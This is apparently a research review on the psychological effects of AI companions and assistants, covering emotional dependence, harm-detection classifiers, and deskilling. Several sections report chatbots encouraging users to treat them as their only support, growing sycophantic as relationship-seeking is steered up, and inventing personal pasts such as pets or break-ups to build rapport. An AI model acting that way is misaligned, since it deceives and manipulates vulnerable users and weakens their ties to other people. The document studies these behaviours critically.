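The other eight cases vary just as much. Two people asked a character called Psychologist about their relationships, and another asked a dating coach about the guilt of having cheated. One man confided in a character about unemployment and money, and one user realised how lonely they had been only after finding comfort in a chatbot. The remaining three involved an imagined break-up, a flirtation, and a brief, ill-tempered chat with a new acquaintance.

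The annotators applied 117 harm labels across the 12 transcripts. The most common were negative emotions (37), dependency (19), anger (14), distress (9) and sadness (7). Both a passing annoyance and a wish not to go on living can count as harms, so the total is a poor guide to severity. The labels are also somewhat circular, because "emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours and "dependency" is one of the 35 harms. In 11 of the 25 cases where emotional dependence occurred with a harm, the harm was dependency. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the behaviours caused the harms.

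They also tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours automatically. The F1 score in the table combines precision (P), the share of a classifier's flags that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases it finds, using the formula 2PR / (P + R). Twelve of the 14 behaviours met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The classifiers missed every instance of the other two, but there were only six. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best result from several ways of prompting the models, all tried on the same data.

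The test sets also contained one positive example for every four negatives, a much higher share than in the real conversations, where emotional deference appeared in only 87 of 12,726 user messages. If the classifier for emotional deference had precision and recall of 0.93 on its test set, it would wrongly flag about 1.75% of the negatives there. At the same rates, it would find 81 of the 87 true cases in the full set of messages but wrongly flag about 220 others, so only about 27% of its flags would be right. That percentage might be higher in practice, because the researchers deliberately made half of the test negatives difficult.

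### False alarms in the search for rare cases

The same arithmetic applies when researchers search for severe harm. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are severe. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the severe conversations, and 99.9% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 99.9% of the rest. It flags 900 severe conversations and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 999 others, so 47% of its 1,899 flags are correct.

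If severe cases are ten times rarer, the classifier finds 90 of them but still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8% of its flags are correct. This is a concern for studies such as Anthropic's, which rate the severity of rare problems across very large numbers of conversations.

Researchers who only want to know how common severe conversations are can correct for false alarms. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divide the result by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. In the first example, (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives the correct answer, 1 in 1,000. But the correction requires a very accurate figure for the false-alarm rate. If the rate were really 0.2% and the researchers believed it was 0.1%, they would see 2,898 flags per million conversations and estimate 2.1 severe conversations per 1,000, more than twice the true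 rate. To distinguish the two rates, people would have to read many thousands of harmless conversations, because 1,000 of them would produce on average one false alarm at the lower rate and two at the higher.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the company does next. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could respond to repeated deference by asking users for their own view before offering advice, which would do little harm to a wrongly flagged user. A company would need much stronger evidence before cutting off someone's access to an AI companion or alerting a third party.

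### Testing the chatbot alone

Some researchers score the chatbot's side of the conversation, which they can do without involving vulnerable people. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) uses AI judges to rate each reply from 0 to 6. A reply scores 0 if it directs the user towards other people, 3 if it is neutral, and 6 if it presents the chatbot as the user's only support. Warmth doesn't affect the score. A reply that says the chatbot is there for the user and suggests messaging their sister scores low, while an equally warm reply that says nobody else understands them scores high. Chen tested this with eight pairs of replies that matched in warmth but differed in direction, and the judges separated them by the full six points.

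Human annotators agreed well on replies at the extremes of the scale, with an alpha of 0.82, but their agreement on those in the middle was close to zero. Chen tested whether more context would help by giving two AI judges 84 replies from the middle range. The judges' scores differed by an average of 1.07 points when they saw only the reply, 0.98 when they also saw the user's last message, and 1.06 when they saw the whole conversation. Chen's explanation is that the meaning of these replies depends on the user's life. "I'm here with you" may be harmless to someone with close friends and risky for someone with none. The test compared only AI judges, so better-trained human annotators might still agree.

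Chen found that a reply could earn full marks on a test of how securely a chatbot handles a distressed user and still score 4 for relational positioning, because it promised unconditional availability. Chen concludes that general safety scores miss this kind of risk. That may be true, but the evidence is limited because human annotators didn't agree on scores in the range that includes 4.

The study's other main experiment compared replies far enough apart on the scale to avoid this difficulty. Chen used a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) to make a model either encourage dependence or keep its distance. Later, Chen replaced the prompt with a generic one and continued both conversations with the same neutral messages. The replies in the two conversations stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The effect levelled off after about six turns, and shuffling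 the turns that had set the stance didn't remove the effect. Chen also introduced messages that shifted the stance. Deleting them from the history reversed the shift, but continuing the conversation hardly did.

The effect didn't require a prompt. When a generic assistant took over a conversation that already had a tone of dependence, the tone persisted. It didn't develop in publicly available conversations in which human supporters had directed people towards other help. If commercial chatbots behave the same way, the old stance may survive when a company corrects its system prompt halfway through a conversation. However, the study has only one author, Chen, who tested small open Qwen and Yi models (7 to 9 billion parameters), mostly on artificial conversations. Project members did all the annotation.

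Chen also counted how often a model invented a past for itself to build rapport. When users shared an experience and invited the model to do the same, one model made up details such as pets or a recent break-up in about 40% of its turns. An instruction not to claim a past reduced this to 1%. The data couldn't show whether these inventions make users more dependent.

Other tests use scripted or simulated users. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) describes several. In Psychosis-bench's 12-turn scenarios, an AI judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 for how far it confirms a delusion and how far it enables harm. SIM-VAIL uses simulated users in conversations of up to ten turns. Each user has one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and wants one of six things from the chatbot, such as agreement with a belief. OpenAI ran a test on suicide and self-harm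 with conversations of up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations grew longer, while the October version was steadier.

Tests like these let companies compare models before release and can show at which turn a chatbot starts to go wrong. But 40 turns is short compared with the hundreds of exchanges Morrin and colleagues describe in harmful cases, and a simulated user doesn't lose sleep or stop seeing friends. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a Carnegie Mellon University team plans to combine simulated conversations with evidence from court documents. These documents describe how real relationships with chatbots developed, but only in cases that led to a lawsuit.

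### Linking conversations to later outcomes

Morrin and colleagues argue that analyzing text alone will not be enough, because a transcript is an unreliable guide to a person's state of mind. Two people can write similar messages while one is calm and flexible and the other is agitated and rigid. Psychiatrists sometimes find that the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts seem detached from reality pose no danger to anyone. A chatbot can also contribute to harm without writing anything unsafe, if the user stays up all night talking to it or withdraws from other people.

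Morrin and colleagues also propose assessing users themselves. After a short conversation with an AI, researchers could ask how certain the user feels about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are, and how strongly they want to continue the conversation. Later, researchers could find out how the user slept and what they did. For serious outcomes, Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected cases and patients to donate their transcripts, which would be linked to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

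Linking donated conversations to health records would let researchers test how well a warning sign predicts hospital admission. Suppose 10,000 people donate their conversations, and a classifier flags 500 of them as showing the sign. If 10 of the 500 enter hospital within a year, compared with 38 of the other 9,500, the flagged group's risk is 2% against 0.4%. Researchers can't calculate either figure from news stories about people who entered hospital, because nobody knows how many similar users stayed well. The comparison wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the admissions, since people who are already becoming ill may talk to it more. To test causation, Morrin and colleagues suggest low-risk, supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as levels of sycophancy.

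The obstacle is privacy, since linking intimate conversations to medical records would require consent, strict access controls and keeping names separate from the data. Companies could monitor their own users more easily, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, especially if a company also used the signs of emotional need to increase engagement.

### Measures and proxies for capture

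The nearest existing measures of capture cover either whether the AI directs the person or whether correction and exit have weakened, but not both. Nguyen and colleagues use the label emotional deference when users give the AI authority over questions such as whether they are overreacting. But someone who asks a chatbot this and then asks a friend isn't captured. Their label for having no need to talk to others is closer to a loss of correction, but it is one of two labels that the classifiers never detected. Among the harms, loss of autonomy and undermined self-trust each appeared in two transcripts.

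Other measures are less direct proxies. Chen's score and the delusion scores in psychosis-bench describe how a chatbot behaves, regardless of its effect on the user. Anthropic's ratings of "disempowerment potential" estimate what a conversation could do to someone, and a 28-code inventory of harmful chat logs records what users and chatbots wrote. Questionnaires on problematic use measure control over time spent with the AI, but a captured person may have full control over that time.

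Morrin and colleagues' suggested questions about certainty and counterevidence come closest to a direct test. Researchers could ask the woman with the moral questions how sure she is of a decision, have her sister explain why she disagrees, and then ask again. They could repeat this with a different decision during a week without the chatbot. If her sister's reasons changed her mind only in that week, this would be evidence that the chatbot was weakening her usual means of correction. The researchers would need to repeat the test with several decisions, because her sister might have a better case the second time. Some people never change their minds when others disagree, so the researchers would also need to know how she responded to her sister before she started using the chatbot.

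## Does regular use make people emotionally dependent?

Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day for about a month makes many people feel more attached to it and more willing to take personal problems to it. Trials of that length haven't shown that this makes people emotionally dependent. Heavier users score worse on dependence and loneliness, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether heavy use caused these problems or resulted from them.

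### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. The personal and non-personal groups received a prompt to discuss each day, while the open-ended group could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on AI, and problematic use.

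The researchers detected no significant effect of topic or voice on any of the four outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so if the personal group had finished the month more dependent than the non-personal group, the topic would have been the likely cause. A first version of the paper, from March 2025, put more weight on small differences between the groups, such as an apparent advantage of voice over text that faded among heavy users.

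The clearer pattern was that, in every group, people who chose to spend more time on ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less, and score higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers had set a minimum of five minutes a day but had not assigned anyone to heavy use. If a participant's partner moved out in the second week, she might become lonelier, see fewer people, and start talking to ChatGPT for forty minutes a night. She would add to the correlation even if the conversations did her no harm, or some good. Adjusting for her scores at the start of the trial wouldn't account for the break-up, because it came later. To test the effects of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people an hour a day and others five minutes.

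The trial also can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. If all nine groups had become slightly more dependent for the same reason, comparing them would not reveal the increase.

### Where people take their problems next

In the same trial, random assignment did affect whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. They answered separately for AI and for humans, at the start and the end. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The non-personal group hardly changed.

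These figures are almost certainly percentage points, although they appear in the paper as percentages. A fuller report on the trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of participants who would choose AI as 25.4% at the start and 31.9% at the end, a rise of 6.5 points. If 11.6% and 9.5% were relative increases on a starting share of about 25%, each would be less than 3 points, and the overall rise could not reach 6.5. Read as points, they average about 7 across three equal groups, counting the non-personal group as zero, which is close to the reported rise. On this reading, a net increase of about one person in nine in the personal group became willing to choose AI.

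The share of participants who wanted human support fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, still a large majority. Participants could choose both AI and human support, so those who began choosing AI hadn't necessarily stopped wanting support from friends. They also reported a preference, which may not match what they do when upset. Still, five minutes a day with an ordinary assistant was enough to produce the change, and nobody had told the model to provide emotional support.

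Shi and colleagues explain the change as path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices more likely. Someone who confides in a colleague and gets a warm response will probably confide in that colleague again, and may gradually stop confiding in others. They argue that people often first confide in a chatbot by accident. A worker asks for help with a tense email, mentions being angry with a colleague, and receives sympathy. The worker now sees the chatbot as a possible source of emotional support.

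Two experiments in the fuller report tested the first step of this process. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Regardless of their choice, the researchers randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

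Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But the sample sizes they report suggest that most of the gap came from the human conversations. Of the 529 people assigned to the AI, 358 (68%) had chosen it beforehand, and that share rose only slightly, to 70.1%. Of the 415 assigned to a person, 258 (62%) had chosen the AI beforehand, and that share fell to 45.5%. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after were worded differently, but it suggests that path dependence works in both directions, and that talking to a person can make people more willing to choose a person over AI.

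The human partners were also strangers, whom the researchers had simply asked to be supportive. People who had wanted a human rated the support they received lower than they had expected. A close friend might have given better support. That may be why far more people preferred humans in the 28-day trial, where the question didn't specify a stranger.

### Liking and wanting

A preference for AI would matter less if people became bored with it. To find out whether they do, researchers need to measure enjoyment separately from the desire to continue. Psychologists call these "liking" and "wanting". They usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Dependence can begin when someone wants something more while liking it less.

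*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether regular use makes people emotionally dependent on chatbots that behave as if they want a relationship. Its two trials included 3,534 UK adults, but only 2,028 signed up for the four-week trial, which had a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday. The other 1,506 had one conversation and answered a survey about a month later.

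Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards a trait. To create theirs, the team assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

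The model continues from a + λv, where a is its usual activation and v is the vector. The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At positive values, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At negative values, it was cold and formal. Written instructions can produce similar differences, but users can override the instructions by asking the chatbot to act more like a friend or a tool. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, and steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

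The study measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so.

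The main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how strongly people agreed each week that they felt sad their conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, and somewhat faster with those versions, even as people felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it. Participants who had used a relationship-seeking version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

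Much of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Because they were facing a real loss, their distress comes closer to measuring dependence than most questionnaire items do. But the researchers didn't check whether anyone slept badly or struggled to cope after daily access ended.

The researchers also let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took extra time. The 44% who did reported much more separation distress than the others. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, which suggests they weren't only being polite. Average goodbye rates didn't differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

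As the model became warmer, engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship rose to a peak at about λ = 0.5, then fell. At λ = 1, the model's displays of emotion and stories about its life seem to have put people off. Companies' models may already be close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time, with the median 2025 model at λ = 0.28.

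To see how many people were affected, the researchers classified participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% as showing signals of "dependency formation". For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into this group, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the figure was one in 11, or about 9 points. Kirk and colleagues call 23 and 11 the "number needed to harm", but the harm is defined only by a pattern of ratings. Someone who liked the chatbot slightly less each week and was slightly sadder to finish would count as harmed, even if they never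 thought about it again.

The month of use brought no measurable benefit to offset this risk. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into scores for emotional and social health. Making the chatbot more relationship-seeking had no significant effect on either score, and the results for emotional health ruled out an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations. People felt better immediately after talking to the friendlier versions, but less so as the month went on. Those who discussed personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated UK policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who debated policy had improved and those who discussed personal problems had stayed level. Discussing personal problems may therefore have failed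 to help people without harming them, although the two topics were tested in separate trials and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

The model also became more sycophantic as relationship-seeking increased. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants experienced. Some of the extra attachment could therefore have come from flattery and agreement rather than jokes or apparent affection. The researchers varied memory of earlier conversations separately, and it had little effect on attachment, even though participants clearly noticed it.

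### More attachment, but no extra dependence

An earlier study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), measured both attachment and dependence in 149 US adults over five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 participants to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress, relationships or health. The other 60 used AI as they normally would. The researchers balanced the two groups on gender, mental health and earlier AI use.

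Attachment ratings on a five-point scale rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other. The paper reports the difference as 33 percentage points, which is the gap between these two relative changes, not a difference in the share of people who became attached. At the end of the study, 36 of the 89 active users (40%) agreed that they felt attached to their AI. One wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

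Dependence rose by about 9% among both active users and the comparison group. The study's questionnaire covered excessive use, withdrawal, loss of control and other signs. At the end, 13 active users (15%) and 9 people in the comparison group (15%) had at least one symptom. Withdrawal rose significantly among active users, by 18%, but it rose by 16% in the comparison group too. Without that group, the researchers could easily have reported that emotional conversations with AI cause withdrawal.

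The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on dependence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 12 points in favour of the active group to 10 against it. A quarter of the participants dropped out. Those who stayed knew the researchers could read their conversations, which may have made them hold back.

Active users also showed no sign of withdrawing from other people. They reported enjoying others' company slightly more than before, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the other group. They became more comfortable asking AI for help with stress, health and social situations, but not more comfortable seeking friendship from it. They were more likely to call AI a main source of emotional support. Nearly everyone disagreed that AI had worsened their mental health, but active users disagreed slightly less.

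A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the same people. Those in the active group, who had held daily emotional conversations for five weeks, did not on average score significantly higher on problematic use, dependence or loneliness once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Their reasons for using AI were more informative. People who reported any social or escapist motive in 2024, such as relieving loneliness or avoiding stress, scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale for problematic use in 2025. Problematic use was also more strongly correlated with using AI to manage feelings and difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). In a statistical model, this emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, and frequency accounted for 22%. Emotional use accounted for most of the link even among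 people who said they wanted AI for practical purposes.

Suh and colleagues propose motives as an early warning of problematic use, but part of this result may come from the questions. The problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage feelings. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same survey. The researchers measured problematic use only in 2025, so some people may already have had a problem when they reported their motives a year earlier. The 35 people who didn't return were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the survey may have missed some of those at greatest risk.

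### Companion apps and younger users

People who seek out a companion app may respond differently from people paid by researchers to use an assistant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US adults who already used Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using it. Of the 331 who continued, 173 had described their chatbots in ways that suggested companionship in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second. People for whom the app was a larger part of daily life at the start were more likely to keep using it, and later used it more for companionship and confided in it more.

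Participants who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being at the second survey, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the first. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that time with the chatbot replaces time with people. In their model, a person one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

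The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, together with chatbot use and well-being. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to Character.AI. The data would look the same if using the app had led them to see fewer people and feel worse. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing answers.

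Random assignment avoids this problem, and a randomized trial of a companion app had more reassuring results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that 183 people took part and that the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion in a follow-up four weeks later. This is evidence against the idea that a companion app is addictive to anyone who tries it, but we can infer less from it about people who seek one out.

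Companions can also help. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. In a newsletter, Metko describes a study of people vulnerable to loneliness in which both a chatbot and a human peer reduced negative mood compared with a control group. The peer appeared to reduce loneliness more. When participants could keep using their chat rooms for another week, the share who kept talking to the peer was more than double the share who kept talking to the chatbot.

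In a survey of older adults in Guangzhou, China, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. But among the people who used AI for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether AI reduced their loneliness or whether dependence increased it.

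The evidence on adolescents comes mainly from surveys, few of which follow the same people over time. The rise in dependence among Chinese adolescents mentioned earlier could reflect the spread of chatbots as well as the effect of using them. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a longitudinal study in China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If that holds more widely, dependence among teenagers is often a sign of another problem. It would still matter, because a distressed teenager who relies on a chatbot may be slower to find other help.

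The review also reports that, among young adults, using AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it to learn was associated with less. This agrees with Suh and colleagues' finding that the purpose of use matters. However, the depression may have come before the AI use.

### Why the results differ

The studies appear to disagree partly because they compared different things.

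| Study | People and length | AI use | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for 4 weeks | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day | Other topics and voices | No significant effect of assignment on dependence; heavier users scored worse |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for 4 weeks | Steered Llama model, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions of the model | More separation distress, no gain in psychosocial health |
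| Chandra and colleagues | 149 for 5 weeks | Four assistants, at least 10 minutes a day | Usual AI use | More attachment, no extra dependence |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 for 3 weeks | Replika | Word games | Word games more habit-forming |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 followed for about a year | Character.AI, as much as they liked | Lighter users | Sustained use went with slightly lower well-being |

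The trials tested small amounts of use. Five minutes a day for 28 days totals 2 hours and 20 minutes, and ten minutes a day for five weeks totals just under 6 hours. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night passes the larger figure on the third night. The trials are good evidence that brief daily use rarely causes serious dependence within a month, but they provide little evidence about such heavy use. Duration also matters, because friendships take time to lapse and routines around a chatbot take time to form. The two year-long studies could have detected such changes, but they didn't set how much people used AI.

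The products differed too. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of one model, so they measured the effect of a friendlier manner, while Chandra and colleagues tested the effect of emotional conversations with whatever manner each company had chosen. Both results can be true, because a warm assistant could cause more separation distress than a cold one even if neither raised dependence scores much above those of people using AI as usual. A product can also change during a study, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Character.AI had altered its models over the year.

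Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Attachment rose in Chandra's study, preference for AI rose in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and separation distress rose in Kirk's. None of these is the same as functioning worse without the AI. A month of light use could make people fonder of a chatbot without changing their scores on a dependence questionnaire.

Finally, people who choose a chatbot differ from people who receive one from a researcher. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the AI's support clearly above a stranger's only if they had chosen the AI beforehand. The AI's replies scored no higher for empathy in those conversations on the researchers' automated ratings, so the difference lay in how people received them. Trials that assign chatbots may therefore underestimate how attached people become to chatbots they seek out. Surveys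 of existing users can overestimate the harm from chatbots, because some users were already lonely or depressed before they opened the app.

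## Do people lose the ability to think or work without AI?

People who let AI give them answers while learning something tend to do worse than others when they later have to work without it. There is much less evidence that AI erodes skills people already have. Several of the experiments gave people AI for less than half an hour, although a few studies followed doctors who worked with it for months.

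Someone can do badly without AI because they never learned the skill, have lost it, or still have it but no longer start or keep going without help. Medical researchers call the second of these "deskilling", which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as the decline of competencies a clinician has already acquired. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* also raises the worry that early-career doctors may never acquire some skills because they get less hands-on experience.

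### Never learning the skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students practising maths. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints without directly revealing the answer, and a control group practised without AI. GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group. The researchers attribute this to students using GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

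The students who used GPT Tutor did about as well on the test as the control group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The hints prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice didn't carry over to the test. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both AI groups were well ahead.

Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers, mostly junior, two tasks using Trio, a programming library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which sponsored the research. The difference is 17 percentage points, not 17% as InfoQ (2026) reports, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The AI group took about 23 minutes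 over the tasks and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. These figures come from a small number of people, since the AI group had only about 26 members and they used the assistant in several different ways. They also chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more interested in learning Trio.

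AI help doesn't always reduce learning. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a game with AI help and 100 played it without. The assisted players held an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for the others. When everyone played without help, the first group led by only a quarter of a disc, with a 95% confidence interval from about half a disc behind to one disc ahead. Practicing with AI had no clear effect on how well they played alone, yet they rated their own success in the unassisted games significantly higher than the others did.

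Within the assisted group, people who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). Relying on the AI may have prevented learning, but weaker players probably had more reason to follow its suggestions, which would produce the same pattern even if the AI had no effect on their skill.

Outside experiments, the problem is hard to detect because people with very different skills can produce the same work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce restrictions on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which of them had entered two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. They can't show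 how good the excluded users would have become without AI. Employers rarely have even this check. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data on AI adoption mostly record people using skills they already have, so they can miss failures to form new ones. It doesn't claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

### Losing a skill already held

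The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it.

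Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

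The study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so something other than the AI may have changed. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but this should have raised the detection rate. Zhou is more concerned that it is unclear how some of the later patients came to be examined without AI, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths, although advanced ones are too rare for a study of this size to settle the question.

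If the fall was real, doctors may have become less attentive rather than less knowledgeable. The Polish researchers, quoted in Scientific American, suggest that constant exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. A doctor who kept that habit with the software off might miss polyps near the edge of the screen.

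A later study with a different design found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

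| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the less experienced doctors had gained an average of about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

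Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. On this view, the loss ends after doctors stop using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) makes this less convincing. A Japanese centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline, even though AI was still in use at the centre. Three years of extra experience could have masked a loss here too.

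The Polish and Norwegian results may also conflict less than they appear to. Both studies report an odds ratio, which is below 1 if the odds of finding something fell. It was 0.69 in Poland (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegian doctors (0.76 to 1.12). A true value of about 0.8 would fit both. At the bottom of the Norwegian interval, the experienced doctors' detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

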